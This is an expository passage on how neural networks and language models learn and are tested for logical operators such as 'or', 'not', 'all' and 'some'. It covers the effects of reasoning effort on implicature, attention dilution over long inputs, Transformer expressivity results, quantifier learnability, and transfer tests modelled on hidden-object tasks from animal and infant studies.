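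In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in 40 open reasoning models, which are language models that can write out their reasoning before they answer. They kept each model's weights fixed and varied only the amount of reasoning. A typical question gave a speaker's sentence, such as "Some teenagers criticize Guy", and asked whether one would conclude that the speaker believes "Not all teenagers criticize Guy". A "yes" reflects the pragmatic reading, which includes the implicature, and a "no" reflects the literal one.

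More thinking made 30 of the 40 models more literal. They gave the pragmatic reading of "some", "or" or both significantly less often, and the result passed checks on the format and wording of the question. Four models moved the other way, one changed only when the answers were "yes" and "no", and five showed no significant change. The researchers did not correct these counts for multiple comparisons. In a smaller group of models tested on a larger set of questions, 47 of 48 shifts remained significant after correction.

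They also tested seven closed models. GPT-5 chose the "not both" reading of "or" 18.8 percentage points less often at high effort than at minimal effort (95% confidence interval: 10.0 to 27.5 points). For "some", the drop was 20.6 points.

Since the weights did not change, these shifts cannot mean that one learned operator replaced another. GPT-5's "or" would look more exclusive in a battery run only at minimal effort than in the same battery run at high effort. Still, the experiment does not show that inclusive "or" is the model's basic operator. A model could have both operators and switch between them, or it could have learned from its training text that logicians use "or" inclusively and follow that rule when it has room to write it out.

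Kou and colleagues also interrupted the models' written reasoning and made them answer. In Qwen3-14B, an open model, the share of pragmatic readings of "or" rose by 18.8 points after the first 128 tokens (short pieces of text) and fell to 0.3% by the end. In many models, the literal reading replaced the pragmatic one as the reasoning continued. The researchers point out that this test shows what a model answers from a partial text, not a hidden interpretation.

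The form of the question also affects the results. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, thinking raised the pragmatic rate on logical words by 19.2 points with yes/no answers but lowered it by 9.7 points when the options were "must be true", "may be true or false" and "must be false". Two checks showed that much of the rise came from a greater tendency to answer "yes". With thinking, the model also answered "yes" more often when the speaker's sentence was missing, and its pragmatic rate fell when the question was reworded so that "no" became the pragmatic answer. Thinking made GPT-5 more literal in both formats.

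### "Or" when "and" is missing

Portelance, Frank and Jurafsky (2024), in *Learning the meanings of function words from grounded language*, found that networks showed exclusive behaviour even though "or" was always inclusive in their training data. The networks answered questions about computer-generated pictures of blocks, and in training "or" occurred only in counting questions such as "How many things are blue cubes or small cylinders?" The researchers then asked a new kind of question, such as "Are there spheres that are small or metal?" If every sphere in the picture is both small and metal, the answer is "yes" when "or" is inclusive and "no" when it is exclusive.

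At first the five networks mostly answered "yes". They answered "no" more often as training went on, and three of the five came to favour the exclusive reading. Portelance and colleagues suspected that "and" was competing with "or", because the two words often require opposite answers. They then trained five new networks without any questions containing "and". About 70% of these networks' answers were inclusive, and four of the five favoured the inclusive reading.

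This fits the idea of competition, but the evidence is thin. If we count only which reading each network favoured, a difference at least this large in the predicted direction would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Removing "and" also took away many questions, including many with yes/no answers, a type of answer that "or" questions never had in training. The exclusive answers also may not have been implicatures. A person can infer "not both" from the speaker's choice not to say "and", whereas these networks may have learned only to give "or" and "and" different answers.

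Young children sometimes make a different mistake, treating "or" like "and". *Why children confuse simple words* (MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, 2016) describes a study in which the linguist Raj Singh and his colleagues tested 59 children, aged three years nine months to six years four months, and 26 adults. They showed them pictures of three boys holding fruit and asked whether sentences such as "Every boy is holding an apple or a banana" were true.

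Singh and colleagues argue that the children reason almost exactly as adults do, rather than having learned the wrong operator. An adult who hears "cake or ice cream" compares it with "cake and ice cream" and concludes that the speaker did not mean both. The children do not make that comparison, but roughly speaking, they can still compare the sentence with "cake" alone and "ice cream" alone. A speaker who meant only cake would have said "cake", and one who meant only ice cream would have said "ice cream", so the children conclude that the speaker meant both. On this account, a child with an ordinary inclusive "or" can give the same answers as someone whose "or" means "and".

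The finding itself is disputed. Portelance and colleagues cite researchers who suspect that the design of the tasks produced it, and studies in which children understood "or" inclusively. The networks also didn't behave as the explanation predicts a child would. Fox, one of Singh's co-authors, says that "or" comes to mean "and" once "and" is no longer among the alternatives. When Portelance and colleagues removed "and" from the training data, the networks interpreted "or" more inclusively and had less difficulty answering "yes" when only one part was true. If "or" had meant "and", the correct answer in those cases would have been "no".

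### Items that separate a reading from an operator

Inclusive and exclusive "or" differ on four items of the battery: addition, exclusion, repetition and the negated whole. Implicature can make an inclusive "or" look exclusive on the first three. Someone who takes "or" to imply "not both" will accept exclusion. They may also reject addition and repetition, because people who know that an object is a circle don't normally call it "a circle or blue" or "a circle or a circle".

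Negating the whole "or" sentence gives a more useful test, because the "not both" suggestion usually disappears under "not". For example, "Jane did not eat cake or ice cream" normally means she ate neither. The table shows the expected results for this test and three others.

| Test | Inclusive "or" with a "not both" reading | Exclusive "or" |
|---|---|---|
| "Not (p or q)", so not p | accept | reject |
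| The speaker has not checked whether both are true; conclude "not both"? | no | yes |
| Both parts are true; is "p or q" strictly true? | yes | no |
| Change the amount of thinking or the wording | the answer may change | the answer stays the same, apart from errors |

A network that lacks the implicature would also pass these tests as inclusive, so they only help once it has shown a "not both" reading on ordinary sentences. The speaker-knowledge test also works only if the network's readings depend on what the speaker knows. Kou and colleagues tested this with "some", using scenarios in which the speaker either had or had not checked every object. The rates of pragmatic readings in the two conditions differed by 84.0 points for the open model gpt-oss-120b at low effort, but by only 4.2 points for Qwen3-32B with thinking on. If Qwen3-32B gave a "not both" reading to an uninformed speaker's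 sentence, that would therefore be poor evidence of an exclusive operator.

Testing the negated whole also has a weakness, since the networks of Langedijk and colleagues failed because of how they combined "not" with "or". One remedy is to ask the network for a situation that makes "not (p or q)" true. A network with an exclusive "or" should sometimes give one where both p and q are true. A network that ignores "not" may do the same, but it will also give situations where exactly one is true, which a negated exclusive "or" never allows.

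The same item helps test whether an "or" that looks like "and" really means "and". If it does, "not (p or q)" is true when only p is true, so the step to "not p" fails. If the operator is inclusive and the listener strengthens it to "and" only in plain statements, the step should succeed.

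## Learned counterparts of "all" and "some"

Four test cases cover the whole truth table for "or", but no set of tests can cover "all" and "some" for collections of every size. Knowing how a network might compute them suggests where it would go wrong. In a Transformer, only the *attention* step carries information from one position of the input to another, so a learned "all" or "some" over a list has to use it.

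### Attention as averaging

A Transformer layer contains several attention *heads*. To produce its output at one position, a head gives each of the n positions it can see a score, e_1 to e_n. It converts the scores into weights and returns the weighted average of the values, v_1 to v_n, that these positions hold:

```
weight_i  =  exp(e_i) / (exp(e_1) + ... + exp(e_n))
output    =  weight_1 × v_1 + ... + weight_n × v_n
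```

The *softmax* function converts the scores to weights that are positive and add up to 1. Some versions first divide every score by a number called the *temperature*, and a lower temperature puts more of the weight on the highest score.

Suppose each of n positions holds one object, with the value 1 if the object is blue and 0 otherwise. If all the scores are equal, every weight is 1/n and the output is k/n, where k is the number of blue objects. Later units can compare this fraction with a threshold. Some object is blue if k/n is above 0, most are blue if k/n is above 1/2, and all are blue if k/n equals 1. "Most" is no harder to compute this way than "some" or "all", although first-order logic cannot define it.

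"Most" has an advantage over "some" and "all" because a threshold of 1/2 is right for a list of any length. For a list of n objects, "some" needs a threshold below 1/n, which shrinks as the list grows. If the training lists have at most 10 objects, a threshold of 0.05 fits every example, but a network that used it would judge "some" false for a list with one blue object among 1,000. For "all", the threshold must move closer to 1 as the list grows, and a threshold of 0.95 would accept a list with 999 blue objects out of 1,000.

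### How a search for one match fades

A head can make a rare match stand out by giving it a higher score. Say that one object is blue and that its score is 5 higher than everyone else's. Since exp(5) is about 148.4, the match receives this weight:

148.4 / (148.4 + n − 1)

With a single match, the head's output is 0.60 among 100 positions and 0.13 among 1,000. If later units output "yes" when this value is above 0.5, the head detects a single match among up to 149 positions and misses it in any longer list.

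When there are several matches, the output depends only on the fraction of positions that match. Ten matches among 1,000 positions receive a total weight of 0.60, the same as one among 100. The output exceeds 0.5 when the fraction is above 1/149.4, or 0.67%, so this head's "some" means "at least about one in 149". It agrees with the classical "some" on lists of up to 149 objects, but on longer lists it would be wrongly false when matches are too rare. An "all" that checks for exceptions in the same way and outputs "true" when it detects none would mean "nearly all", because it would miss rare exceptions on long lists.

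This idealized calculation assumes one head, a temperature of 1, equal scores for all non-matching positions and the same advantage at every length. A real network has many heads and layers, and its later units might distinguish 0.13 from 0, the output when nothing matches.

The fading does not depend on these details. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that if the highest and lowest scores among n positions differ by at most δ, no position's weight can exceed exp(δ)/n at a temperature of 1. They also prove that the scores in a standard Transformer stay within fixed bounds if its input vectors come from a finite set, so the weight on any single position must approach zero as n grows.

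On a piece of code about 4,000 tokens long, δ averaged 5.69 and 5.82 across heads in two versions of Gemma, an open language model. An advantage of 5 is therefore realistic, but the largest values were 14.78 and 32.74. A head that gave one match an advantage of 14.78 could keep half its weight on that match among 2.6 million positions, so in some heads the weight on a match would not fade at any practical length.

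For one match to keep half the weight, its advantage has to grow like the logarithm of n. The advantage must be 4.6 for 100 positions and 6.9 for 1,000, and it must rise by 2.3 with each further tenfold increase. Training on short inputs does little to make it that large. Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with one head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head focused sharply on the right item at those sizes, but its weights spread out as the sets got larger.

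Fading can hide an operator that a network has learned correctly. In *Attention at Absolute Zero*, Mohsenvand (2026) trained networks on a similar task, picking the item with the highest priority from sets of up to 16. One of his designs looks for the item that no rival outranks, so it relies on "no", the negation of "some". When it counted the rivals with soft weights, its accuracy fell to 42% on sets of 4,096. He then kept the trained weights but read the scores at zero temperature, which keeps only the best-scoring candidates and the number tied for best. Accuracy was at least 99.96% at every size, so the network had learned the right comparisons and the averaging had caused the errors.

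Lowering the temperature does not always help. Mohsenvand's ordinary softmax networks had small errors in the scores themselves, which had no visible effect with 16 items but determined the result with thousands. Veličković and colleagues also warn that zero temperature can reduce a trained Transformer's accuracy, because the wrong item sometimes has the highest score. When lowering the temperature does help, it is evidence that the network had already learned the necessary comparisons, since the change cannot supply them.

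### What idealized Transformers can express

Several groups have proved which quantifiers a Transformer could express in principle. They treat the input as a string of symbols and ask which sets of strings some Transformer could distinguish from all other strings. The answer depends on how they simplify attention and arithmetic.

In *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023) study transformers in which each head puts all its weight on one position with the highest score. Such a head can compute "all" by looking for a position that lacks the property, returning 0 if it finds one and a default value of 1 otherwise. The transformers' only information about position comes from a mask, which lets each position attend only to positions on one side of it. They can express exactly what first-order logic with an ordering of positions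 can, so they can compute "some" and "all" at any length, but not "most". Yang and colleagues present this model as a step towards understanding real transformers, which use soft attention, but they note that trained heads often focus on very few positions.

*A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) keeps soft attention and lets the number of bits in each number grow with the logarithm of the input's length. It shows that first-order logic with a majority quantifier can describe every such Transformer. The majority quantifier means "at least half the positions have this property", so "more than half are blue" is expressed as "it is false that at least half are not blue". The result is an upper bound, and Merrill and Sabharwal believe that many sentences of this logic correspond to no Transformer.

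The growing precision matters because, with a fixed number of bits, a weight of 1/n eventually rounds to zero as n grows. By their estimate, ordinary 16-bit numbers allow equal weights over about 100 million positions, while 8-bit numbers allow only about 2,000.

Transformers can no longer count once we account for rounding. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, Li and Cotterell (2025) fix the precision everywhere and show that transformers can then express exactly what a logic with "and", "not" and "at some earlier position" can. This logic can still express "all earlier positions" as "no earlier position fails", but it cannot express "most".

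Their proof also shows that "some" can fail when too many positions match. The matching positions' equal weights all round to zero, and the head returns the same output as if there were no match. A network with only this layer would therefore have a "some" that worked for a few matches and failed for many. A second layer can fix this. The first layer marks each matching position at which the head detected an earlier match. The number of marks is limited because the head stops detecting matches once there are too many. The second layer checks for a marked position, and if it finds one, there were at least two matches. Joining the two layers' results with "or" gives the right answer for any number of matches.

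*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) studies Transformers that round everything except the sums inside attention. These Transformers match a logic that compares counts of positions. In this logic, "some a" means that the number of a's is at least 1, "all a" means that the number of other symbols is 0, and "most a" means that the a's outnumber the other symbols.

The number of layers in the Transformer equals the depth to which counts are nested in the formula, and deeper formulas can express more. Experiments tested this with networks trained to predict the next symbol in strings of alternating blocks of a's and b's. According to the theory, k layers can handle k + 2 blocks but not k + 3. Networks with one layer scored 100% on three blocks and 22% on four, and networks with two layers scored 100% on four and 51% on five. So a network might handle "some" and "all" separately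 but lack the layers for a sentence that nests several quantifiers.

### Why expressible does not mean learned

A proof that Transformers can express "all" shows that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. The standard example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an even number of a's. Researchers have constructed soft-attention Transformers that compute parity, but training does not produce them in practice. Theoretical limits can also be too strict. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that trained Transformers recognize strings with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, a task that fixed-precision results rule out only at string lengths no one uses.

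In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) trained Transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. The best predictor of success was whether the task can be expressed in C-RASP, a small programming language equivalent to the counting logic. C-RASP can express "every symbol is 1", "there is an a" and "there are more a's than b's", so all three quantifiers should generalize to longer inputs.

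Transformers should fail to generalize to longer inputs on some combinations of "some" and "all". One example is "the last object that is either blue or red is blue", which in first-order terms means that some object is blue and all the objects after it are neither blue nor red. This pattern is known as a flip-flop, and C-RASP cannot express it. According to *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026), experiments have confirmed that Transformers fail to generalize to longer inputs on tasks that contain it. A network could therefore pass every test of "some" and "all" on their own and still fail on a first-order sentence that combines them.

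The positive prediction also has limits. The mathematical guarantee behind it assumes a learner that *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes as idealized: a series of Transformers, trained on longer and longer inputs, that settles on a single algorithm. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no general procedure can compute how long the training inputs would have to be. A test that stops at 150 symbols would barely reach the length at which the head in the earlier example starts to fail.

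All these results also concern a single pass through the network. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their proof no longer holds when a model can add its own output to the input. These theorems do not limit what a language model can do by writing out a check of each item on a list.

### Which quantifiers networks learn easily

Another line of research measures how quickly networks learn a quantifier that the experimenter has chosen. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) review this work, including their own early experiments from 2019, in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*. In those experiments, they trained LSTMs to classify sentences such as "gleeb of the dots are red" as true or false of a given sequence of objects. Each network learned two invented words at once, and they compared how soon it reached and kept 95% accuracy on new examples for each word.

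The first comparison was between "at least 4" and "at least 6 or at most 2". "At least 4" is *monotone*, because turning more dots red cannot make it false. "At least 6 or at most 2" is not monotone, since it is true of two red dots, false of three and true again of six. Over 30 runs, the networks regularly learned the monotone quantifier faster. They also learned "at most 3", which is monotone in the other direction, faster than "at least 6 or at most 2". In another experiment, the networks learned "at least 3" more easily than "the first 3" or "the last 3", which depend on the order of the objects.

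In a final comparison, the networks learned "not all" and "not only" equally well. "Not all circles are red" depends only on the circles, while "not only circles are red" depends on what else is red. Linguists call quantifiers of the first sort *conservative*, and widely hold that all words like "every" and "most" are. The networks may have learned both equally well because the input treated the two properties symmetrically. *Neural Networks and Quantifier Conservativity* (2018) points out that nothing in a code with one slot for each combination of the two properties would lead a network to favour one slot over another.

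Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2021) had networks learn from other networks in chains of 300 generations, with ten small networks in each generation, starting from random quantifiers. Each new network saw only some of its predecessor's judgments and had to infer the rest. Nearly monotone quantifiers emerged under many settings, although they are extremely rare among random quantifiers.

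Later work supports the main finding. Haberland and Steinert-Threlkeld (2025) tested a much wider range of quantifiers and found that the more monotone ones were easier to learn. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Cognitive Thermometers*, report that the order of difficulty is largely the same for LSTMs and Transformers, and that ease of learning predicts monotonicity better than the length of the quantifier's shortest formula does. They acknowledge that no such order can hold for every possible learner and set of meanings.

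These results don't suggest that training prefers "all" and "some" to "most", since all three are monotone and ignore order. The experimenters also chose the target and labelled every example, so how quickly a network learns "at least 4" is weak evidence about which quantifier it would acquire if no one specified one.

### Items that separate "all", "most" and "all within a short list"

A learned "all" could differ from the classical one in at least three ways. It could mean "most", it could mean "nearly all", like the fading search in the example above, or it could check only part of the list, such as the last ten objects. The table shows the result each version gives for "all the objects are blue", where an exception is an object that is not blue.

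| List | All | Nearly all (fading search) | Most | All of the last ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 objects, no exceptions | true | true | true | true |
| 10 objects, 1 exception | false | false | true | false |
| 1,000 objects, 1 exception, in first place | false | true | true | true |
| 1,000 objects, 1 exception, in last place | false | true | true | false |
| 1,000 objects, 10 exceptions, in the first ten places | false | false | true | true |

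On lists of ten, only "most" can be distinguished from the other candidates, and only when the list contains an exception. Random lists make the candidates even harder to tell apart. If each object is blue with probability 1/2, a list of 1,000 will almost never have exactly one exception, so the tester has to construct the examples that distinguish them.

Even a wrong answer on a long list could come from either a fading search or a limit on the length of list the network can handle. A researcher can distinguish them by adding blue objects until the network starts to accept the sentence, first with one exception in the list and then with two. The fading head would change its answer at 150 objects with one exception and at 299 with two, while a length limit would change the answer at the same length in both cases. A researcher should also ask the network about the exception itself, for example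 "Is the first object blue?" If it answers correctly and still accepts "all the objects are blue", it can read the exception, and the error arises when it combines the objects.

The same test works by adding irrelevant objects. If one circle out of ten is red, "all the circles are blue" stays false however many blue squares we add. If a head also gives weight to the squares, adding them would dilute the effect of the red circle.

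To test "some", each list should contain many objects that are not blue and either one blue object or none. The question should say "at least one", because "some" can suggest "more than one" or "not all". Another list should contain only blue objects, to catch the failure Li and Cotterell describe, in which the network treats too many matches as none. Language models should take all these tests in two separate runs, one requiring an immediate answer and one allowing them to write out their reasoning.

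## Testing whether an operator works outside the domain it was learned in

A network can pass every item in a battery of tests for "or" and still have an operator that works only on a limited range of inputs, such as text. For example, it might infer "blue" from the sentences "it is a circle or blue" and "it is not a circle", but fail to make the same kind of inference from a video of a ball rolling behind one of two screens.

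An operator may also fail when it is combined with other operators in unfamiliar ways. The networks of Langedijk and colleagues handled "not" and "or", but could not negate an "or" when their training data had no examples of that pattern.

Finally, the operator may stop working beyond a certain depth. Depth can mean the number of operators nested inside one another in a sentence, such as the four in "not (a or not (b and c))", or the number of steps in a proof. A network might handle long proofs made of simple sentences but fail on a single deeply nested sentence, so a tester should vary the two separately.

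### Measuring transfer

The basic test compares two tasks that have the same logical form and different material:

1. Train the network on task A, or find a task on which it already succeeds.
2. Build task B, which needs the same inference, and check that the network can recognise each single fact in B.
3. Test the network on B without further training.
4. If it fails, train it on B and count how many examples it needs. Compare that number with the number a control network needs.

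Success at step 3 is the best evidence of a general operator. Faster learning at step 4 is weaker evidence, and how much weaker depends on the control. If an untrained network needs 10,000 examples to learn B and a network that has learned A needs 3,000, the second needs 70% fewer, but part of that reduction may come from having learned to recognise objects. A better control is a network that has first learned a task with the same material as A but a different rule, such as "and" instead of "or". If that network needs 4,000 examples to learn B, the reduction due to the rule is only 1 − 3,000/4,000 = 25%.

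A network that succeeds on both tasks may have learned "or" twice, once for each task. To check, a researcher can retrain the network on A so that "or" becomes false when both parts are true, and then test B again. If the answers on B change in the same way, the two tasks share at least part of the operator. If the answers on B stay the same, the result is less clear, because retraining may only have added an exception for A.

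### The hidden ball

Traylor, Feiman and Pavlick ran this kind of test on vision networks in *Can Neural Networks Learn Implicit Logic from Physical Reasoning?* (2023). They adapted a task that psychologists use with animals and with children too young to talk. A ball disappears into place A or place B, and the subject then sees that the ball is not in A. A subject that reasons by exclusion should infer that it is in B.

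The networks had no built-in bias towards logical reasoning. The researchers were looking for forms of "or" and "not" that work in one domain, which they call implicit. Even a clear success would therefore have shown only an operator that works in one domain. Research in psychology suggests that such forms may come before general logic, both in a child's development and in evolution.

The networks learned to track objects while they were hidden behind other objects, but did not infer the ball's location by exclusion. They still failed the test after training on a task that was logically identical to it but looked different.

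Experiments with transfer learning, in which a network trained on one task goes on to learn another, gave a more positive result. The networks did pick up a structural similarity between tasks that call for the same inference. Traylor and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned some useful abstractions, though not enough to pass the established test. The experiments don't show which similarity the networks picked up. It could be the whole inference, or just the rule that a place seen to be empty is not worth considering.

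The failure also has more than one possible cause. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) finds that vision Transformers handle simple comparison tasks in two stages, first representing the objects and then comparing them, and reports that a fault in either stage can prevent a general solution. Similarly, a network might fail on an unfamiliar scene because it misidentifies the ball before it applies any logic. This is why step 2 of the procedure matters. Tracking objects well in the training scenes is only partial evidence that the network recognises the same facts in scenes that look different.

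*Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes a network in which one component compares the same bit in the codes of two objects. An unfamiliar object has an unfamiliar code, but the pattern of matches and mismatches has already appeared in training. The network's accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers trained it on very few objects, although on unseen shapes it lost as much accuracy as the Transformers they compared it with. The researchers built in the comparison, so it is not a learned operator. To transfer to new objects, an operator learned by an ordinary network would also have to respond to how the parts are related rather than to what they are.

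### Whether exclusion needs "or" and "not"

Psychologists disagree about what success on the hidden-object task would show. Feiman, Mody and Carey (2022), in *The development of reasoning by exclusion in infancy*, distinguish what "not" and "or" contribute. "Not" rules out place A, and "or" links the two places, so that ruling out A makes the subject more confident that the object is in B. A subject with only "not" would search in B because it is the only place left, without becoming more confident that the object is there.

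Feiman and colleagues point out that exclusion relies only on treating "A is empty" and "the ball is in A" as incompatible, so the task does not require a classical "not". Incompatible statements can both be false, as "it is a circle" and "it is a square" are of a triangle. With a classical "not", exactly one of "it is a circle" and "it is not a circle" is true.

Josep Call published the best-known animal version in 2004. An experimenter hid food in one of two cups, then showed chimpanzees, gorillas and bonobos that one cup was empty. They chose the other cup almost perfectly from the first trial. Some monkeys, parrots and elephants have succeeded too, but an animal that simply avoids empty cups would do equally well. *Grey parrots use inferential reasoning based on acoustic cues alone* notes that most species have trouble when they must tell whether a container holds food from the sound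 it makes when shaken. This harder version also requires the animal to infer from silence that a container is empty, so an animal that fails may still be able to infer that food missing from one container is in the other.

Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey designed a four-cup version to separate "it might be there" from "it must be there". The experimenter puts one reward in cup A or B and another in C or D, then shows that A is empty. The table gives the probability that each cup holds a reward, as judged by a subject with both operators and by one that only rules out the empty cup.

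| Operators available | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Or" and "not" | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "Not" only | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A subject with both operators should always choose B. A subject with only "not" has no reason to prefer any of the three remaining cups, so it should choose B a third of the time.

The same design would suit a network that gives a separate probability for each cup. Many networks instead produce probabilities that must add up to 1. With two cups and one ball, lowering the probability of A then automatically raises that of B, so the link between the cups comes from the network's design instead of a learned "or". A test with one ball also cannot distinguish inclusive from exclusive "or", because the ball is never in both cups.

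*Recent developments in parrot cognition* describes a test of the grey parrot Griffin in which two experimenters each hid a piece of nut on their own side of a barrier. In *Problems and Mysteries of the Many Languages of Thought*, Mandelbaum, Dunham and colleagues (2022) count this work, along with studies of baboons, chimpanzees and infants, as some evidence for the full inference in creatures without language. In *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task*, Jones and Call (2025) still describe the role of such inferences in animals' decisions as intensely debated.

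Failure with four cups is ambiguous as well. According to *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, animals and young children often choose a certain reward at about the same rate as one with a 50% chance. Brian Leahy and Carey explain this with a "minimal model": the subject imagines one location for the uncertain item and then treats the guess as a fact. Such a subject could infer correctly that B holds a reward and still choose C. The control is a three-cup trial in which the subject sees a reward go into one cup, so finding the certain cup requires no exclusion.

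Search speed is another measure of confidence. In a study that Feiman and colleagues review, an object was behind one of three screens, and the researchers timed how quickly children and dogs moved to the last screen after finding nothing behind the other two. Five-year-olds sped up, as expected if each empty screen made them more certain that the object was behind the last one, but dogs slowed down, as if they were losing hope of finding anything.

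Much of the dispute about infants concerns a film of a snake and a ball whose tops look the same. A screen hides both, a cup scoops one up, and the snake then appears from behind the screen. When it appeared, infants of 12 and 19 months shifted their gaze towards the cup and their pupils widened. Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues took these as signs that the infants had inferred by elimination that the ball was in the cup. Feiman and colleagues offer a simpler account, "1-to-1 mapping", in which the infant remembers a snake and a ball, learns where the snake is, and matches the remaining object with the remaining place. The infant need never have considered that the snake might be in the cup, and makes a genuine inference without using "or" or "not".

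This explanation does not apply to the task with two cups and one object. Feiman and colleagues found that children failed this task, and another about which objects make a machine work, at 15 months, showed fragile success at 17 months and succeeded robustly by 20 months. They regard the two-cup task as better evidence for "not" than for "or". The snake-and-ball film and the two-cup task therefore give different ages for what may look like the same ability, and an experimenter who tested a network with only one of them would be similarly unsure whether it had that ability.

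### An operator for one domain

Mandelbaum and colleagues, citing Elisabeth Camp's 2009 essay *A language of baboon thought*, ask whether some operators might be usable only for reasoning in a particular domain. For instance, an animal might be able to rule out hiding places but not candidates for the highest-ranking member of its group. Such an operator would have the classical role within its domain and no role outside it.

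A toddler who hears that the ball is not in the bucket and searches elsewhere may be following a rule about places, such as "avoid that location", rather than reasoning by elimination. To rule this out, *A Continuity in Logical Development* requires that the reasoner use the same pattern of inference whatever the reason for rejecting the alternative. The researchers therefore looked for the same behavioural sign of elimination across domains, a "double-check" of the alternative that the child goes on to reject.

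Children who can rule out an option for one reason may fail to do so for another. *Epistemology for Beginners* reports an experiment with 13 two-year-olds. When a negated statement ruled out one box, 11 chose the correct one. When the clue was a puppet's false assertion, 10 tended to follow the puppet's advice. Eight children passed the first task and failed the second, and none did the reverse. Either they did not extend exclusion to false statements, or they had trouble understanding that the puppet's statement was false. A reviewer suggested that the children who passed the first task were only obeying what they took to be an order to avoid a box.

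Language may help children apply exclusion to a new task. Grigoroglou, Hackeek and Ganea (2024) briefly trained children in exclusion before a search task that used no language. Two-and-a-half-year-olds succeeded if the training had included sentences such as "there is no coin in X cup", and failed if they had only seen that a cup was empty. A comparable experiment would train a language model on exclusion in one format, with and without the word "not" in the examples, and test it in another format.

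Another test is whether the conclusion can be used in other reasoning. *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world* reports that infants inferred the identity of a hidden object and used it to learn what another agent prefers. This is evidence against a process completely isolated from other reasoning. But the infants could have identified the object by 1-to-1 mapping, so the result is better evidence of how they used the conclusion than of how they reached it.

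### Adding operators one at a time

Research on proof depth has gone furthest with language models. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that leads to correct answers. Each problem listed facts and rules in invented five-letter words, followed by four candidate conclusions, only one of which could be proved. The simplest problems used only "if-then" rules. Later problems added "and", "not", "or" and "all" in turn, while keeping the earlier operators.

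For each logic and each maximum proof depth D, they counted the number of training steps T that a model needed to reach 90% accuracy on new problems. The results fit the formula

T = a × D^γ

where a is a constant for each logic. The exponent γ measures how quickly the cost of training rises with proof depth. If γ is 1, doubling the depth doubles the cost; if it is 2, doubling the depth multiplies the cost by four.

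| Operators in the problems | γ | Cost when depth doubles |
|---|---|---|
| if-then | 1.05 | × 2.1 |
| + and | 1.67 | × 3.2 |
| + not | 1.77 | × 3.4 |
| + or | 2.11 | × 4.3 |
| + all | 2.60 | × 6.1 |

Several checks suggest that the increase comes from the logic rather than the wording. Adding empty phrases such as "and True" and "or False" to the if-then problems left the exponent about the same. Length doesn't explain the increase either. If-then problems of depth 96, about 3,000 tokens long, took 80 training steps, while problems with all the operators took 98 steps at depth 8 and only 744 tokens. The smallest increase in the ranking, from "and" to "not", is less certain, because the two exponents were too close to tell apart when the researchers measured training in tokens or computation instead of steps.

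The exponent of 2.60 describes the whole set of operators, including rules that the model must apply to more than one person, so it doesn't measure any single operator. It also depends on the training method. For problems with "if-then" and "and", the exponent was 1.33 with training that raised the depth gradually, 1.70 with depths mixed from the start, and 2.36 with training on only the hardest problems. That last exponent is higher than the one for problems that also include "not" and "or". Each curve covers a limited range of depths, and most come from a single run.

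The exponent also doesn't show how a network acquires "or", because Qwen3-4B had already learned from a large amount of text before this training. Reaching 90% doesn't show whether the model's "or" is inclusive or exclusive, because the problems rely on two kinds of inference that are valid for both. When a rule gives "cat or dog", a problem either rules out one alternative or has both lead to the same conclusion. These are the battery's elimination and cases items.

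With all the operators present, the models trained to depths 12 and 14 fell to about chance on problems roughly three times as deep as those they were trained on. Occasional slips would probably cause a gentler decline. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time at its training depth, slips at a constant rate, and needs three times as many steps at three times the depth. It should then be right at least 0.9³ = 73% of the time, well above the 25% expected by chance with four candidates. A constant rate of slips therefore doesn't seem to explain the failure on longer proofs, but the cause could be the search for a proof rather than any operator.

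The training also carried over to different material. After training with all the operators, the model's average score on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 49.4% to 60.1%. With about 100 training steps for each logic, training on if-then problems raised the score by 2.3 points, and training on the full set raised it by 6.3. However, the models also learned to write longer chains of reasoning, which could improve benchmark scores without changing how they handle "or" or "all".

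### Machine-checked proofs

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. OpenAI says the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. The checked proofs refute the simple claim that neural networks cannot produce arguments that obey formal logic.

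They leave open how the network produces them. In Lean, the step from "p or q" and "not p" to q can look like this:

```
example (p q : Prop) (h : p ∨ q) (hp : ¬p) : q :=
  h.resolve_left hp
```

The rule for eliminating p is already in Lean's library. To write this line, a network has to choose that rule and supply its arguments in the right order, but Lean guarantees that the step is valid. Lean also rejects faulty attempts, so a collection of accepted proofs does not show how often a network gets such steps wrong.

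A valid proof can conceal that a network has learned only part of an operator's role. A network that never used elimination to infer q directly from "p or q" and "not p" could still reach q by considering each case. If p is true, it contradicts "not p", and a contradiction implies anything. If q is true, there is nothing left to prove. The checker would accept this proof too. To find out which inferences the network supports, a researcher would have to record its unaided steps, including those the checker rejects, and compare them with how it handles the same inferences outside mathematics.

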